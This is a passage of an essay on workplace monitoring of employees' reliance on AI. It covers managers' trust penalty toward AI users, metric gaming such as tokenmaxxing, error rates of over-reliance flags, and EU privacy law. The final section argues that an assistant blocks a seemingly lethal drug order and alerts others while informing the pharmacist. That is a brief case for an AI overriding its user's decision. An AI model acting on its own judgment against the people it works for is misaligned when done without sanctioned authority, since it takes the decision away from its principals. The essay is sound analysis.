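The instructors couldn't see the chats, so their trust is weak evidence that the summaries were accurate. One instructor asked for a way to inspect the details for students at risk. The evaluation didn't test the risk flags against what students had done or learned. It also couldn't show whether teachers would make better decisions with the dashboard, or whether students would ask fewer questions if they knew their teacher would get a summary. Ma and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

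The students' comments are probably more useful than their ratings. Several were happy to share which concepts they had asked about, but one wanted to keep "immature ideas or incorrect hypotheses" private. Another didn't want teachers to see how many questions they had asked, in case it looked like too many, but the dashboard shows the number of messages in each session. A third student warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism would set students against teachers and make students less willing to use the AI.

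A workplace version could leave out the message counts and show each employee the same summary her manager gets. She should also be able to open the original conversation, which the privacy protection would otherwise hide, because it is her best defence if the summary is wrong.

### How knowing about AI use changes a manager's judgement

Even an accurate report can harm someone unfairly, because managers tend to trust people less once they know that AI was involved. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker published six studies of this effect in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 392 managers played a game for real money. A worker had written a social media post and reported how many minutes it took. The manager could accept the reported time or pay to verify it. Managers saw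 only whether detection software had classified the post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised, not the post itself.

Managers had a 68% predicted probability of relying on a worker's time report if the worker had written the post alone, 24% if an AI had generated it and 11% if the worker had plagiarised it. These figures measure reliance under the experiment's payoffs, not the share of employees whom managers trust in general. Managers earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report and nothing for relying on an exaggerated one, while verifying left them with $1.00. If verifying pays $1.00 whatever it reveals, a manager who wants to earn the most should rely on a report only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be honest. Such a manager who thinks that 70% of unaided writers and 60% of AI users report their time honestly would trust the first group and verify the second. The large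 drop in reliance could therefore come from a fairly small difference in how honest managers think the two groups are.

AI users can also exaggerate more, since the post may have taken them only two minutes. But the managers also rated AI users lower on ordinary trust questionnaires, and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the workers seemed.

The penalty didn't depend on how important the task was, and managers who used AI themselves imposed it too. According to Belizovsky (2026), in *מחקר* ("Study"), the sixth study found the penalty among academic supervisors judging real work by graduate students. The penalty remained when the organisation merely permitted AI use, but it shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers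 to Use AI?*, writes that the penalty holds even where employers encourage AI. This overstates the result, though a smaller penalty may well remain.

The University of Arizona describes 13 earlier experiments, with more than 5,000 people, in which people who revealed that they had used AI were also trusted less. The evaluators included hiring managers and legal analysts, and a positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. Carrier Management (2025) describes a survey in which professionals found AI-assisted emails polished but had doubts about managers who used a lot of AI help for routine messages.

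A reporting scheme should therefore leave out AI use that is irrelevant to the decision. If the manager learns that an AI wrote 80% of the analyst's words, he will probably think less of her and still not know whether the report is sound. It would be more useful to tell him that she opened 37 of the 40 references. An employer that wants people to use AI should also say so, because permission alone may not protect them.

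### Hiding AI use and staging it

People who expect to be trusted less for using AI have a reason to hide it. Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers found that mistrust of an organisation discourages its workers from disclosing their AI use, according to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*. An analyst who uses a chatbot on her own phone will appear in the company's records to work without AI, and the company will lose control of any client data she types in.

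Others may use the company's AI but hide it, for example by retyping its answers or swapping in synonyms. A manager who rewards low similarity scores may then reward the people who best disguise the AI's text.

When employers reward AI use, some employees use AI unnecessarily to raise their usage figures. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and an internal ranking called Kirorank scored staff on their activity on Kiro, its AI platform for developers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some staff had agents perform unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking, which used computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. This is called tokenmaxxing, after the tokens that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. Amazon dropped the ranking and said it had never been an approved tool. According to Tom's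 Hardware, it also restricted who could see usage statistics for whole teams. But Fortune (2026) reports that several employees had told the *Financial Times* they worried managers were watching their usage anyway, and that one described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

In an October memo, Amazon's engineering leaders called measures such as token counts "deeply flawed" but defended using them carefully, because the measures had correlated well with results (Terkowitz, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, 2026). That correlation could have arisen because the best teams adopted AI first, and it may weaken as more people try to raise their counts.

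The memo gives managers more sensible advice, which is to look at the teams near the bottom and top of the range of AI use and find out why the low users aren't benefiting and whether the heavy users are delivering more. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to talk to, though some teams will always be at the bottom, however well they work. Under the memo, engineers who find that AI doesn't help them should document why, and the leaders promise to treat this as a finding rather than as poor performance.

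At Meta, an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", which covered about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker. It was taken down after press reports. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, by June 2026, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting employees' AI use because of the cost. Such limits will reduce usage whether or not employees rely on AI more wisely.

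Asking people how they used the AI isn't a reliable alternative, even if they have nothing to hide. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis and again at the recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

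They may have found the agent's arguments convincing, and neither option was wrong. But a manager reading their explanations would hardly have guessed how much the agent had influenced them. Team totals might give a better idea. If 17 of 20 analysts make the same debatable choice, it would be worth finding out whether the AI suggested it to all of them.

### How a flag accuses the wrong people

Suppose a company has 200 staff, and 20 of them over-rely on AI by its written standard. It buys software that flags 80% of people who over-rely and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The software flags 16 of the 20 and 18 of the other 180. The manager gets a list of 34 people, more than half of them wrongly flagged, and four people who over-rely aren't on it.

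If b is the share of staff who over-rely, c the share of them that the software catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = b × c ÷ [b × c + (1 − b) × f].

The result depends heavily on how common over-reliance is:

| Staff who over-rely | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 | about 3 | about 20 | 14% |
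| 20 of 200 | 16 | 18 | 47% |
| 60 of 200 | 48 | 14 | 77% |

For nine flags in ten to be right when 20 people over-rely, the software could wrongly flag only about 1% of the others.

Running the software every month would add to the harm. If its mistakes are independent from month to month, someone who never over-relies has a 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. If the mistakes come from a person's lasting habit, such as dictating text that the software classifies as pasted, it will wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, and their manager may mistake the repeated flags for proof.

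A second check helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose the manager talks to each of the 34 flagged people about a recent piece of work, and the manager's judgments have the same error rates as the software's, but the errors are unrelated. About 13 people who over-rely and two who don't would still be flagged, so 88% of the flags would be correct. But about seven of the 20 people who over-rely would be missed. Another program reading the same logs would help much less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

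The flags are more useful for estimating a total. If the company knows the software's error rates, it can calculate

number who over-rely = (people flagged − f × all staff) ÷ (c − f) = (34 − 20) ÷ 0.7 = 20.

Because of chance errors in the flags, the true number could plausibly be from about 8 to 32. That range is too wide for ranking departments but may be enough for deciding whether to offer training, which the manager can do without seeing names. The company must first measure the software's error rates by testing it on staff whose reliance it has assessed in some other way.

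### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers overseers' awareness of automation bias, but it doesn't require employers to score their staff for it. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as managing workers, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Employers should check the date in the current text of Article 113.

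Software that reports on reliance may itself count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Once the rules apply, an employer will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. Article 14 will also cover the system, so managers will have to watch for automation bias in themselves when reading its reports. This seems a real danger. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other employees.

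Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers in the EU therefore probably can't use webcams or skin sensors to detect which workers are bored with checking the AI's output.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers chat logs and keystroke records that identify a person. An employer needs a legal basis for collecting them, must tell people what it collects and why, and may collect only what its purpose requires. Consent is rarely a sound basis at work because employees can seldom refuse freely. The GDPR also restricts serious decisions that software makes alone. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human review and contest the result.

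In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. It criticised the Romanian courts for not establishing whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring and its extent, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. Employees in the United States generally have less protection, and the rules vary by state. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

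### An assistant that reports on its user

The assistant that helps the analyst write could also report on her to her manager. Its record of her work is detailed partly because people ask an AI things they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. If those questions might reach her manager, she will probably ask fewer of them or take them to another chatbot. She may also stop admitting when she is unsure, which is when the assistant could help her most.

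Before an employee starts using the assistant, she should know what it reports, to whom and why. If she asks whether her manager will see a conversation, the assistant should tell her the truth, or say that it doesn't know. If the manager asks it "Does she check her work?", the assistant shouldn't answer from her conversations unless the company has told her that the assistant gives such reports. Otherwise any manager could get an appraisal based on months of her private questions just by asking for one.

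A worker's consent can't justify a compulsory scheme, since she may fear for her job if she refuses. Her consent means more for optional parts, such as sharing a conversation in which she caught a serious mistake.

A worker can contest a report only if she sees it. She should normally get it before her manager does, and be able to add a correction and ask someone other than her manager to examine the original record. A report is also much easier to contest if it describes events. She can hardly disprove "She relies too much on AI and rarely checks it," but she can respond to "The report went to the client with two sources that I had found but couldn't open. I warned her about both beforehand. I don't know whether she checked them elsewhere."

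This version also shows the assistant's part in the problem. If it had left out that the AI supplied the two sources, the analyst would have taken all the blame. The company should set a date for deleting such reports and should not use reports collected for training as evidence in a disciplinary case.

### When safety justifies individual reports

Team totals can hide one person who misses far more of an AI's errors than everyone else. Suppose 20 pharmacists each check the same number of drug doses that an AI has proposed. Nineteen of them each miss 10% of its dangerous errors, and one misses 70%. The team misses 13%, which might not alarm anyone, but that one pharmacist accounts for more than a quarter of the missed errors. Privacy is a weak reason for not finding out who it is, because the patients bear the risk and have no say in how carefully anyone checks.

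Reports on individuals are easiest to justify when the person's check is one of the last barriers before serious harm, and they should cover that check, not the person's use of AI in general. For example, a hospital needs to know whether a pharmacist catches wrong doses, but not whether the pharmacist uses AI to write emails.

How much evidence the hospital needs depends on how it will use that evidence. A few missed errors are enough to justify having a colleague double-check his work for a week. If the hospital did this for all 34 people in the earlier example, at an hour a day each, checking the 18 wrongly flagged people would take 90 hours. That is worth the time if one of the other 16 would have let a fatal dose through. Dismissing someone or taking away his licence requires far more tests, as the airport data showed.

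A single incident can be serious enough to report at once, for example if a pharmacist approves what looks like a lethal dose seconds after it appears. The assistant should block the order if it can and alert whoever can protect the patient. At the same time, it should tell the pharmacist what it has done, because he may know something about the patient that makes the dose correct.
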